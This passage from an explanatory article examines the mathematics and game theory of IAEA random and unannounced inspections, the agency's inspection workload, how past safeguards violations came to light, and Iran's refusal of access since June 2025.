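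One discovery can't show how often unannounced inspections catch violations, because nobody knows how many they miss. Fordow was also under unusually close inspection. A plant that gets twelve random visits a year would have about a 15% chance of a visit in any given five-day period. The IAEA did not publish how many unannounced visits it was making at Fordow, so the five days don't show how quickly it would find a similar change elsewhere.

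By 1 February 2023, the IAEA had increased its inspections at Fordow and was still discussing further measures with Iran. Such measures depend on continued access. Iran later restricted access so much that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant between the military attacks of June 2025 and early September, according to the IAEA (2025).

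## The probability of being chosen and of being caught

A surprise visit exposes a violation only if inspectors choose the right facility, arrive while evidence remains, and recognise it. The chance of catching the violator is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, so it can be low even when the chance of a visit is high.

### Visiting the right facility

Suppose that an inspectorate has N similar facilities to cover and draws n of them at random for one visit each. Every facility then has a selection probability of n/N. Now suppose that k of the facilities are breaking the rules. C(N, n) is the number of different sets of n facilities that the draw could produce, and C(N − k, n) of those sets contain only honest facilities. Since every set is equally likely, the chance of visiting at least one violating facility is:

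1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

The earlier example of a store with 100 containers used the same formula, with containers in place of facilities. The table gives the results for 100 facilities and 20 visits.

| Facilities with a violation | Chance of visiting at least one | Chance of finding at least one, if inspectors recognise 90% of the violations they visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 68% | 64% |
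| 10 | 90% | 87% |

The last column needs a slightly longer formula. If the draw happens to include i of the violating facilities, and inspectors recognise each violation with probability q, they miss all of them with probability (1 − q)^i. The detection probability is therefore:

1 − Σ [C(k, i) × C(N − k, n − i) / C(N, n)] × (1 − q)^i

The sum runs over every possible value of i. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues derive the same formula for items inside a plant. In their version, q depends on the measuring instrument and on how much material is missing from each item.

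Random inspections catch widespread violations much more easily than a single one. If only one of N facilities is cheating, the chance of visiting it in n inspections of different facilities is n/N. With 100 facilities, a 90% chance takes 90 visits.

The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, calculated how many sites inspectors would have to visit in North Korea for a 90% chance of finding a violation. It assumed that they would recognise 91% of the violations at the sites they visited. If five of the roughly 400 buildings at the Yongbyon nuclear complex were hiding something, inspectors would have to visit 164 of them. If ten of the country's 14,000 underground facilities were hiding something, they would have to visit about 3,206. The results depend heavily on the assumed number of violating sites, which the institute says would have to come from intelligence and an educated guess.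 If only one building at Yongbyon were in violation, inspectors would have to visit 396 buildings instead of 164.

### Arriving while the evidence lasts

The calculation above is enough for a violation that leaves permanent evidence, such as a missing fuel assembly that nobody can replace. Misuse, however, may leave only temporary evidence. The signature duration, T, is how long evidence remains visible to an inspector, counted here from the start of the violation.

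If a facility gets one visit in the year, on a random day, and a signature lasts T days, all within that year, the chance that the visit falls during the signature is T/365. For a signature of 90 days, this is about 25%. If the facility has only a 20% chance of getting that visit, the chance of detection is 20% × 25%, or about 5%. A violator that did this once a year for ten years would have about a 60% chance of escaping detection every time.

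An inspectorate can also ignore the calendar year and visit at a constant random rate, so that each day has the same small chance of a visit whatever happened before. With an average of λ visits a year, the chance of no visit on a given day is 1 − λ/365. Over T days, the chance of no visit is this number multiplied by itself T times, which is very close to e^(−λT/365), where e is about 2.718. If q is the chance that the inspector recognises the violation, the detection probability is:

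P = q × (1 − e^(−λT/365))

The table gives the results for inspectors who always recognise a violation (q = 1).

| Average visits a year | 30-day signature | 90-day signature | 365-day signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 1 | 8% | 22% | 63% |
| 4 | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| 12 | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |

The chance of detection depends only on the product of λ and T, so four visits a year with a 90-day signature give the same chance as twelve with a 30-day signature. An inspectorate that can make evidence last longer, for example with environmental samples or tamper-proof logs, can make fewer visits. With a 90-day signature, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% means increasing visits to each facility from 2.8 to 9.3 a year.

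Multiplying by q assumes that inspectors who miss the evidence once would miss it on later visits too, perhaps because they lack the right instrument. If each visit is instead an independent chance to recognize the evidence, the probability of detection is 1 − e^(−qλT/365), which is higher. With four visits a year, a signature that lasts 90 days and a 50% chance of recognition, the first formula gives 31% and the second gives 39%.

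### When fixed dates work and when they fail

Fixed inspection dates can work better than random ones. If a facility gets four visits a year, one every 91 days, the visits are certain to detect any signature that lasts 92 days. If the inspectorate drew the four dates independently at random, the chance of detecting it would be only 69%, because the dates would sometimes leave long gaps.

If a violation's signature lasts 30 days and the violation begins at a random time, fixed visits have a 33% chance of catching it and random visits have a 29% chance, as in the enrichment-plant example. But if the violator knows the fixed dates and starts the day after a visit, the fixed visits will miss the violation, while random visits still have a 29% chance.

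### Krieger and colleagues' planning tool

An inspectorate can schedule random visits in many ways, and some give a higher chance of detection for the same effort. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) studies how to choose between them for inspections that look for misuse of declared facilities. Krieger works at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, and three of the four co-authors work at the IAEA.

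The team first set out the inputs that the calculation needs, including the signature duration T. They then defined the set of all possible random inspection models, where a model is in effect a rule for drawing visits, and presented four examples. For any such model, they derived two probabilities:

- the chance that the inspectorate selects a facility at least once in a year;
- the chance that it detects a misuse within T days of its start.

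A planner needs to look at both the chance that a facility is visited and the chance that a violation there is detected. Suppose there are ten facilities, five visits a year and a violation whose signature lasts 90 days. One rule draws five different facilities and visits each on a random day. Each facility then has a 50% chance of a visit, and the chance of detecting a violation there is 12.3%. The other rule draws from all ten facilities afresh for every visit, so it may pick the same one twice. A facility's chance of at least one visit falls to 41%, and the chance of detection falls to 11.7%.

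Drawing a different facility each time looks better on both measures, but only if the violator decides when to act before the year starts. Otherwise, an operator can wait for its visit, knowing that it won't be inspected again until January, as with the once-a-year visits to twelve reactors.

Krieger and colleagues recommend using the model with the highest detection probability for the given inputs, unless the inspectorate adds constraints such as a maximum number of inspections or a requirement for maximum unpredictability. They point out that this model is hard to find. A computer can find the best value of a number by trying higher and lower values, but here it has to search among rules, which have no such order.

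They also built a software prototype, TRIPS (Tool for Random Inspection Planning in Safeguards). Because it was a prototype, the paper is not evidence that the IAEA uses it to plan real inspections. TRIPS deals with when and where to inspect. Bevill, Binner and Norman, in *SAMPLAN*, describe the IAEA's separate toolkit for deciding what to measure on site.

### Inspection games

A State that plans a violation chooses its timing based on what it expects the inspectors to do, and the inspectors know this. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, can be used to analyse this problem. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) credits Dresher and Kuhn with introducing inspection games in the early 1960s, with arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in mind.

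Kolokoltsov and Yang give a simple example. An operator that breaks the rules gains 2 if no inspector comes and loses 1 if one does. An operator that complies gets 0. The inspector loses 2 by missing a violation, gains 1 by catching one, and loses 1 by visiting an operator that complied.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always came, the operator would comply and the visits would be wasted, but if the inspector never came, the operator would violate. The solution is for both to act at random. The inspector should come with a probability of 2/3, because the operator's expected payoff from violating is then 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, the same as from complying. A similar calculation gives a probability of 1/4 that the operator violates. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

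The right inspection probability depends on the operator's gains and losses, not the inspector's. If a successful violation became more valuable to the operator, the inspector would have to inspect more often, even if inspections became more expensive.

### One visit and three possible dates

The next game also involves timing. An inspectorate can visit a facility once a year, on one of three dates. The operator can violate once, and the evidence is visible only on the date of the violation. The operator gains 1 if it violates and escapes detection, loses 1 if inspectors catch it, and gets 0 if it complies.

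First suppose the operator has to choose its date before the year begins. The inspector's best plan is to give each date a probability of 1/3, because the operator would choose any date with a lower chance of inspection. The operator then faces a one-third chance of detection and an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission, solved a version of this game with other values for the gain and the penalty. In that version, the operator would comply if the penalty were more than twice the gain.

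Now suppose that the operator can see whether the inspector has come. If the visit happens on the first or second date, the operator can safely violate on the next one. If neither date brings a visit, it knows that the inspector will come on the third and complies. It therefore gains 1 in two years out of three, and inspectors never catch it. The inspector can do better by changing the probabilities, which can be found by working backwards from the last date:

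1. If one date is left and the inspector has not yet come, the inspector is certain to come. The operator complies and gets 0.
2. If two dates are left, let p be the chance that the inspector comes on the earlier one. An operator that violates at once expects (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. If it waits, it gets 1 when the inspector comes, because the last date is then safe, and 0 otherwise, so it expects p. The inspector's best choice makes the two equal: 1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3. The operator's expected gain is 1/3.
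3. If all three dates are left, an operator that violates at once again expects 1 − 2p. If it waits, it gets 1 when the inspector comes and 1/3 otherwise, so it expects p + (1 − p)/3. These are equal when p = 1/4, and the operator's expected gain is 1/2.

The inspector should therefore visit on the first date with probability 1/4. If there is no visit then, the inspector should visit on the second date with probability 1/3, and otherwise on the third. At the start of the year, the three dates have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The inspector tends to wait because the prospect of a visit protects the facility only until the visit happens.

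In the solution, the operator also acts at random. Until the inspector visits, it violates with probability 1/4 on the first date and 1/3 on the second, and it complies on the third. After the visit, it violates at the next opportunity.

This is a small case of the game that Dresher analysed, in which an operator counts the inspector's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general solution. If n dates and one visit remain, and the penalty is b times the gain, the inspector should come on the next date with probability 1/(n + b), and the operator can expect (n − 1)/(n + b) times the gain. With three dates and a penalty ten times the gain, the operator can still expect about 15% of the gain. The expected gain stays above zero however large the penalty is, so the threat of punishment never fully deters an operator that can wait until the visits run out.

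Von Stengel also allows for several violations with different rewards. A State might steal material in stages, for example, and value the last theft most because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. The inspector's best probabilities don't depend on how many earlier thefts have succeeded, which is useful because an inspector who was absent doesn't know that number.

The inspector can improve the outcome by committing to the random schedule in advance and telling the operator the probabilities, but not the dates. In von Stengel's model, the operator then complies for as long as any visits remain. *Decision procedures for safeguards systems* (1990) has a similar result for how an inspectorate decides whether a State has broken an agreement. The State complies with certainty if the inspectorate announces its procedure, and violates the agreement with some probability if it does not. Keeping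 the rule secret may therefore do more harm than good. Paragraph 84 of INFCIRC/153, under which the IAEA is to share its general programme of unannounced inspections with the State, is compatible with announcing the rule.

### A fixed number of visits or an average number

The operator in the three-date game benefits from knowing that there is exactly one visit. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) compares this with a game in which only the expected number of visits is fixed. It concludes that if the operator can watch the inspectors, a fixed number of visits has no deterrent effect, but a fixed expected number can have one.

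In the example, the inspectorate could give each date an independent one-third chance of a visit, which still averages one visit a year. The table compares the schedules when the penalty equals the gain.

| Schedule | Operator's average gain if it chooses its date in advance | Operator's average gain if it watches the visits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one visit, equal chance on each date | 1/3 | 2/3 |
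| Exactly one visit, chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Separate 1/3 chance on each date | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With separate chances of inspection, the operator learns nothing from watching, and a penalty of more than twice the gain deters it either way. The workload is uneven, as with the quarterly draw among reactors. The facility gets no visit in 30% of years and two or three in 26%. Krieger and Avenhaus note that this approach may cost more. An inspectorate with many facilities could absorb the variation more easily, because a quiet year at one would often coincide with a busy year at another.

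The condition for deterrence follows from the operator's expected gain. If P is the chance of detection, d the gain from a successful violation and b the penalty, violating is a bad bet when P × b is greater than (1 − P) × d. This means:

P > d / (b + d)

The left side depends on technical matters, such as the number of visits and the chance that inspectors recognise a violation, while the right side depends on politics. Krieger and Avenhaus call safeguards effective if the State's best strategy is to comply, and an inspection strategy efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost.

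### If the aim is early detection

In the games above, the operator wins if no inspector comes in time. An inspectorate may instead want to find a lasting violation, such as the theft of spent fuel, as early as possible. Suppose it makes one visit during the year and the inventory verification at the end of the year is certain to reveal the theft.

Avenhaus and Krieger found that if the operator has to choose in advance when to steal, the best random schedule gives an average detection time of 1/e of a year, or about 134 days. If the operator can react to the visit, the detection time rises to half a year. With a visit at time t, an operator that steals on the first day goes undetected until t, while one that steals right after the visit has the rest of the year, 1 − t. The best the inspector can do is minimize the longer of these times by coming exactly halfway through the year.

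The best schedule against a watchful operator is thus a single fixed date, and randomness adds nothing. This agrees with Sanborn's 1992 result for a spent-fuel pond. It also helps explain why experts could disagree about random inspections even when their mathematics was correct. Avenhaus and Krieger sorted the possible assumptions by how each side plans, whether inspections can happen at any time or only on set dates, what the inspectorate is trying to achieve, and which measurement errors can occur. They analysed four of the 36 resulting models in detail.

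### Unpredictability and guaranteed coverage

If inspections occur at a constant random rate, the operator can never count on a period without one, but any particular facility may go unvisited. With an average of one visit a year, 37% of facilities receive none in a given year and 14% receive none in two years.

If the inspectorate instead guarantees exactly one visit on a random day each year, the operator is again safe once the visit is over. With a 90-day signature, the visit in 75% of years leaves at least 90 risk-free days before the end of the year. In the other years, the operator can choose not to cheat.

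The same conflict arises when there are too few visits to reach every facility each year. Suppose again that there are 100 facilities and 20 visits a year:

- If the inspectorate draws from all 100 each year, every facility always has a 20% chance. But 33% of them will go five years without a visit, and 11% will go ten.
- If it works through the whole list in random order, it reaches every facility within five years. A facility that it visits in the first year then knows that it is safe for the next four.
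- It could use ten visits to work through the list and draw the other ten from all 100 facilities. It would then reach every facility within ten years, and no facility's chance of a visit in any year would fall below 10%.

Under the mixed scheme, the last ten facilities on the list can still work out that they are due for inspection. The inspectorate could prevent this by keeping the list secret and starting a new one at an unannounced time, but it would then need a few extra visits to keep its guarantee.

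Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, sought inspection schemes that would guarantee a probability of detection without guaranteeing a visit. *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* (Lu and Teichmann, 1991) proposes a method that meets set targets for detection probability and timeliness with less effort, and that can apply to one plant or to facilities across a whole country. Lu's *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time* extends the idea to visits that can begin at any moment. These schemes do not rely on average detection time, which can be short even when some violations go unnoticed for much longer.

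### Do the assumptions hold?

The games assume that the violator is rational. In the three-date game this is a cautious assumption, because an operator that makes a mistake only helps the inspector. For example, if the operator ignored the visits and violated on a random date, an inspector using the schedule of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would catch it a third of the time instead of a quarter.

Deterrence is more fragile because it works only if the State believes the risk of being caught is high enough. A State that underestimates the inspectors may break the rules anyway. Some breaches also come from carelessness or misunderstanding, which fear of punishment and well-timed inspections do little to prevent.

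The payoffs are hard to know. Avenhaus and Krieger wrote in 2010 that practitioners had not yet estimated them, and so mostly used detection time instead. The chance of detection needed to deter a State depends heavily on these estimates. By the formula above, it must be over 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain, over 50% if the two are equal, and over 75% if the gain is three times the penalty. An inspectorate can't determine which figure applies by studying reactors, because it depends on how the State weighs the weapon against the penalty.

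The size of the penalty also depends on what governments do after the inspectors report. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that a serious international response may take weeks or months, longer than the State might need to finish a weapon. Detection within the critical time would then be a win for the inspector in the model but might change little in practice.

The simple games also leave out false alarms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the IAEA's advisory group gave the agency numerical goals in 1977 that included the probability of a false alarm as well as the probability of detection. A false alarm hurts both the inspector and the operator, so the inspector's loss is no longer the operator's gain, and the games are harder to solve. Avenhaus and Canty have solved games of this kind for an operator that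 reacts to visits.

The weakest assumption for nuclear safeguards is probably that facilities are independent. Kolokoltsov and Yang note that very few models have more than one inspected party, and most of those treat the parties as separate. A State sees the visits to all its facilities and can choose where to cheat. If the IAEA visits important facilities with a 50% chance and minor ones with a 5% chance, the State will prefer a minor facility if it would serve the State's purpose. The selection probabilities therefore have to reflect how useful each facility would be to a violator, and no useful facility should have a near-zero chance of being selected.

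Canty, Stein and Avenhaus (1987), in *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards*, modelled a State's whole nuclear industry as one game, with the detection probability as the inspector's payoff. They argued that the IAEA should not apply the same minimum detection probability to every State's fuel cycle. Sanborn and Lu note that the paper's example would have meant a radical departure from IAEA practice, and that the model ignored time and did not let inspectors spend more effort at one facility than another. Avenhaus and Krieger (2013), in *Distributing inspections in space and time*, later studied which of a group of identical facilities to visit and when, which the paper's subtitle calls "a difficult problem".

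A State can also split a violation between places. Bevill and colleagues describe an enrichment plant where the State needs 75 kg of uranium-235 but each cylinder of enriched uranium contains only 60 kg. The least risky plan is to empty one cylinder and take the rest from the depleted uranium, which inspectors would have an 11% chance of noticing. By a rough calculation from the same figures, they would have about a 16% chance of noticing any plan that used only one kind of material. An inspectorate that checks each group of material against a separate target would therefore overestimate its chance of detection.

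Splitting a violation between facilities is less attractive if each part remains easy to recognise. In the example of 100 facilities and 20 visits, a State that commits one violation, which inspectors recognise 90% of the time, has an 18% risk of being caught. Dividing the violation between five facilities lowers that risk only if the chance of recognising each part falls below about 20%. That could happen with thefts small enough to be hidden by measurement error, but it is less likely with rearranged pipes, which are just as easy to recognise in a small plant as in a large one.

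## What random inspections have saved and what they have found

The IAEA adopted random inspections so that it could make fewer visits without giving violators a time when they know no inspector will come. Its yearly statistics show roughly how much effort this saved. It is much harder to establish what the inspections caught or prevented, since a State that escapes detection doesn't appear in any statistics.

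### The saving in inspection effort

A 2024 statistical study tried to measure how integrated safeguards, remote monitoring and voluntary contributions from member States affected the IAEA's workload, counted in person-days of inspection. Integrated safeguards include the random interim inspections at reactors. Voluntary contributions can pay for equipment and training but not for inspections.

The data came from the IAEA's published reports for 1980 to 2022 and consist of one worldwide total per year. The study used linear regression, a method that estimates how much one quantity changes with each of several others while the rest stay the same. Besides the three changes, the calculation included the calendar year and four things that add work: the amount of nuclear material, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the number of additional protocols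 in force. It gave these results:

- Each additional State under integrated safeguards went with about 176 fewer person-days a year. This effect was statistically significant in every version of the person-day model.
- Each additional stream of remote data went with about 2.5 *more* person-days. The IAEA had estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days in 2010. Inspectors may have filled the time they saved with other work, as the study suggests, or the IAEA may have installed most of the equipment where its workload was already growing.
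- Voluntary contributions had no measurable effect on person-days.
- Each additional protocol went with an increase about as large as the reduction from integrated safeguards.

The saving of 176 person-days is too large to take literally. The IAEA applied integrated safeguards in 69 States in 2022, so a saving of 176 person-days in each would total about 12,000 a year. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, including travel. On these figures, the IAEA would have needed nearly twice its actual effort without integrated safeguards, which is hard to believe.

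The likely cause is that additional protocols and integrated safeguards spread over the same years, so the regression cannot separate their effects well. Every State under integrated safeguards also has an additional protocol, and the two estimated effects nearly cancel out. According to the study, the extra work from a protocol should be temporary, but the model counts it for as long as the protocol is in force. When the study measured effort by the number of inspections instead of person-days, integrated safeguards had a significant effect only when the four workload factors were left out. The study is good evidence that integrated safeguards reduced inspection effort, but poor evidence of the size of the reduction.

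Other estimates are smaller. In 2004, when few States were under integrated safeguards, Xerri and Nackaerts estimated a saving of about 5% of all person-days, and about 20% at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. Cooley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that ending the quarterly visits to light water reactors had saved "several hundred days of inspection". In the IAEA's 1985 example, dropping the interim visits at all 115 light water reactors then under safeguards would have saved 460 to 690 person-days a year, which supports that estimate.

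This saving came from fewer visits, not from random selection alone, after the IAEA extended the timeliness goal for spent fuel from three months to a year in States with the broader conclusion.

### The workload today

According to its latest figures, the IAEA carried out slightly fewer field verifications, but at more places. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Nuclear Engineering International, and the 2025 figures from Sada El-Balad.

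| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field verifications | Over 3,000 | Over 3,000 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Facilities and other locations | Over 1,300 | Over 1,300 | Over 1,400 |
| States for which the IAEA drew a safeguards conclusion | 189 | 175 | 179 |

The drop in conclusions after 2023 comes from the States that still had the old small quantities protocol, 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. It does not mean that inspectors found more violations.

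The IAEA spent 14,000 calendar days on about 3,000 verifications in 2023, an average of nearly five person-days each, including travel and rest. Equipment covers the periods between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

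The IAEA's funding has not kept pace with this work. In 1985 the Geneva Group, the largest contributors to the United Nations, recommended that the agency's budget rise only with inflation. The budget has grown faster than that a few times, such as after the Chernobyl accident, but has otherwise stayed roughly level. In World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* (2026), Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, described working conditions as more financially strained than ever.

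Inspecting one difficult country can also draw staff away from work elsewhere. To verify the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the IAEA set up an office of more than 250 people. Most came from other parts of the safeguards department, which did not permanently replace them.

### How the main violations came to light

Iraq's case changed safeguards more than any other. Inspectors visited its declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers to search. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying parts of large electromagnetic enrichment machines while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July. Its main enrichment plants were at sites it had never declared.

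Some of the work did take place at Tuwaitha. Iraq irradiated undeclared uranium in a declared reactor there and separated a few grams of plutonium. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also planned to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. An inspection that November found the fuel still in place, and Iraq revealed the plan only in 1995, after a senior official defected.

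Inspectors discovered North Korea's violation while inspecting a declared site. Its safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, and the chemistry of the plutonium and waste indicated that workers had separated plutonium several times over several years. U.S. satellite images also pointed to two undeclared waste sites. When the IAEA demanded access to them in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

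Neither case depended on a surprise visit. Later ones came to light in a variety of ways:

| Case | What revealed it | Part of it at a declared site |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2002 | An opposition group named secret sites at Natanz and Arak | Small plutonium experiments using the Tehran research reactor |
| Libya, 2003 | Libya gave up its weapons programme after talks with the United States and the United Kingdom | Irradiation of undeclared uranium at the Tajura research reactor |
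| South Korea, 2004 | The government reported enrichment experiments; IAEA samples had already contained traces of plutonium | Plutonium separation at a research reactor site in Seoul |
| Egypt, 2004 | IAEA staff found clues in papers by Egyptian nuclear scientists | Irradiation of undeclared targets at the Inshas research centre |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor | Undeclared uranium at a small reactor near Damascus, which IAEA samples revealed |
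| Iran, from 2018 | Outside information, followed by IAEA samples, pointed to old undeclared sites | None |
| Iran, 2023 | An unannounced inspection at Fordow | All of it |

The old undeclared sites in the Iranian case from 2018 are Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) links all three to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and criticises Iran for not giving a technically credible explanation of the material there.

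Some of these cases stay open for a long time. Syria and the IAEA did not agree on practical steps to resolve their outstanding issues until August 2026, according to the Syrian state news agency (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*).

With Iraq and North Korea, this makes nine cases, and in eight of them a random draw among declared sites could have reached at least part of the violation. But in Iraq, Libya, Syria and the Iranian case of 2002, the part at the declared site was a small experiment, and the plants that could have made a bomb were elsewhere. A random inspection at the Tehran reactor would not have led inspectors to Natanz unless samples or questions at the reactor had raised wider suspicions.

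Even in the right building, inspectors might have found nothing. Before 1996, they did not routinely take environmental samples. They mostly counted fuel, and could easily miss a few undeclared targets in a research reactor. In Syria, samples from the declared reactor contained a kind of uranium that was not in the State's declared stock. The sampling mattered more there than the timing, because the traces had outlasted the activity. Of the nine cases, only Fordow is known to have been discovered through a surprise visit.

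### Detection and deterrence

Inspections can also deter violations, which leaves nothing to find. The public record contains no confirmed case of a State secretly taking a significant quantity from its declared stocks while inspectors had normal access. Three explanations fit this equally well: hardly any State wanted to do it, some wanted to but feared detection, or some did it and were not caught.

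The table gives the chance that inspections would miss every violation, assuming that they catch each one with the same probability, independently of the others. The smaller this chance, the more strongly a record of no detected violations suggests that none occurred.

| Number of violations | Detection probability 20% | Detection probability 50% | Detection probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
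| 5 | 33% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 14 | 4% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |

Even with a detection probability of 20%, it would be surprising if inspectors had missed 14 violations, but they could easily have missed one or two. Finding no violations is therefore decent evidence against widespread diversion but weak evidence against a single careful violator, who is the main worry in nuclear safeguards. It doesn't measure deterrence, because the record would look the same whether inspections had deterred ten governments or none.

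The best evidence that inspections deter cheating is where States chose to cheat. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret plants, although misusing an existing site would often have been cheaper. This suggests that they expected inspectors to notice large violations at declared sites. But the choice has other explanations. A small research reactor can't enrich uranium, and a secret plant is also hidden from foreign intelligence and air forces.

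Iraq left its safeguarded fuel alone for years, but when it faced a war in 1990, it decided to use the fuel. In terms of inspection games, the gain from a successful violation had risen and the penalty had lost much of its force, so a chance of detection that had once deterred Iraq was no longer enough.

Random inspections are even harder to assess. A proper test would compare violations under fixed and random schedules in otherwise similar States, but there are far too few known violations to do this. The IAEA also uses integrated safeguards in the States where it has found the least cause for concern, so if those States had fewer violations, random inspections might not be the reason.

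### Criticisms and the IAEA's replies

Critics have questioned whether the IAEA discriminates among States and whether its inspections would catch a violation in time.

**Timeliness.** The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within a month, although it estimates that a State could turn either material in metal form into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's paper on timely detection objected that inspectors could meet this goal and still arrive after the State had finished. The gap between the detection goal and the time a State needs is wider for spent fuel in States with the broader conclusion, where the goal is now a year.

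The IAEA can reply that the 7 to 10 day figure is deliberately pessimistic, and that under its revised planning procedure it estimates how long each State would really need. This is a good answer for a State with power reactors and no reprocessing experience, but not for one that already has highly enriched uranium and the equipment to enrich it further. Random visits don't help much there, because making visits random doesn't shorten the gap between them unless they also become more frequent. Only continuous monitoring or very frequent inspection would shorten it.

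The IAEA has published general levels of detection probability, but not its targets for individual States or the probabilities it achieves. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a reduced programme still gives a reasonable chance of detection. The IAEA has responded by explaining its method to governments while keeping the results confidential. It could publish more without helping violators, for example a minimum selection probability for a whole group of similar reactors. Von Stengel's model suggests that announcing this might even improve deterrence.

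**Reliance on the broader conclusion.** If the IAEA wrongly concludes that a State has no hidden plants, it cuts the inspections that might have revealed the mistake. The IAEA replies that it reviews the conclusion every year and never presents it as absolute assurance. The agency also often withholds the conclusion. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 63 States with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force were still waiting for it in the IAEA's report for 2025. Ukraine again did not receive it because the war kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material.

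These measures do guard against complacency, but the Ukrainian case does not show whether they would work against a hidden plant, because the IAEA knew that it could not reach the material in Ukraine. The IAEA would get no such warning if a State successfully hid a plant, and the yearly review can correct a mistake only if new information turns up.

### The pandemic

Covid-19 made it hard for inspectors to travel and even harder for them to arrive without warning. Some drove across Europe, and the IAEA chartered aircraft to reach some places. In 2021 inspectors spent an additional 2,136 calendar days in quarantine, more than 14% of the total calendar days in the field that year.

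Quarantine largely prevents the IAEA from surprising a country, because the government knows inspectors are coming if they have to spend a week or two in a hotel before visiting a plant. If the country has many reactors, the IAEA can still hide which one it will visit and on which day, but if there is only one, the government learns almost everything about the visit when the inspectors land.

Remote monitoring helped preserve continuity of knowledge while travel was difficult, but it could not replace surprise visits, because cameras cover only the places where the IAEA has already installed them. Inspectors who already live in the region are a better substitute if local rules let them move around. The yearly totals don't show how many random or unannounced inspections the IAEA postponed or turned into announced ones.

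### Iran since June 2025

The pandemic delayed IAEA visits, but Iran has refused them, and the agency has had no access to the enrichment sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. At the time of the attacks, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

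The IAEA has never inspected the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the attacks began. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Inspections continued for a time at sites that the attacks had not damaged. The IAEA (2026) told its Board that they resumed at the Bushehr power plant at the end of August 2025. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once except the Karun power plant, which was in early construction and had no nuclear material, according to the US television station WDEF's report *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The IAEA had told Iran that it would continue to give advance notice of visits to these facilities.

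None of this helped with the most dangerous material, Iran's highly enriched uranium. In July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month goal for this material. In January 2026, it warned that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no material had been diverted. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable", according to another IAEA report (2026). A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on the nuclear sites.

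The position in November 2026 was a deadlock:

- In a report on 13 November, the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections and called access "critical", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.
- Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported.
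- On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the Board, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.
- Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the interruption confused cause and effect, in the account of Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state media.

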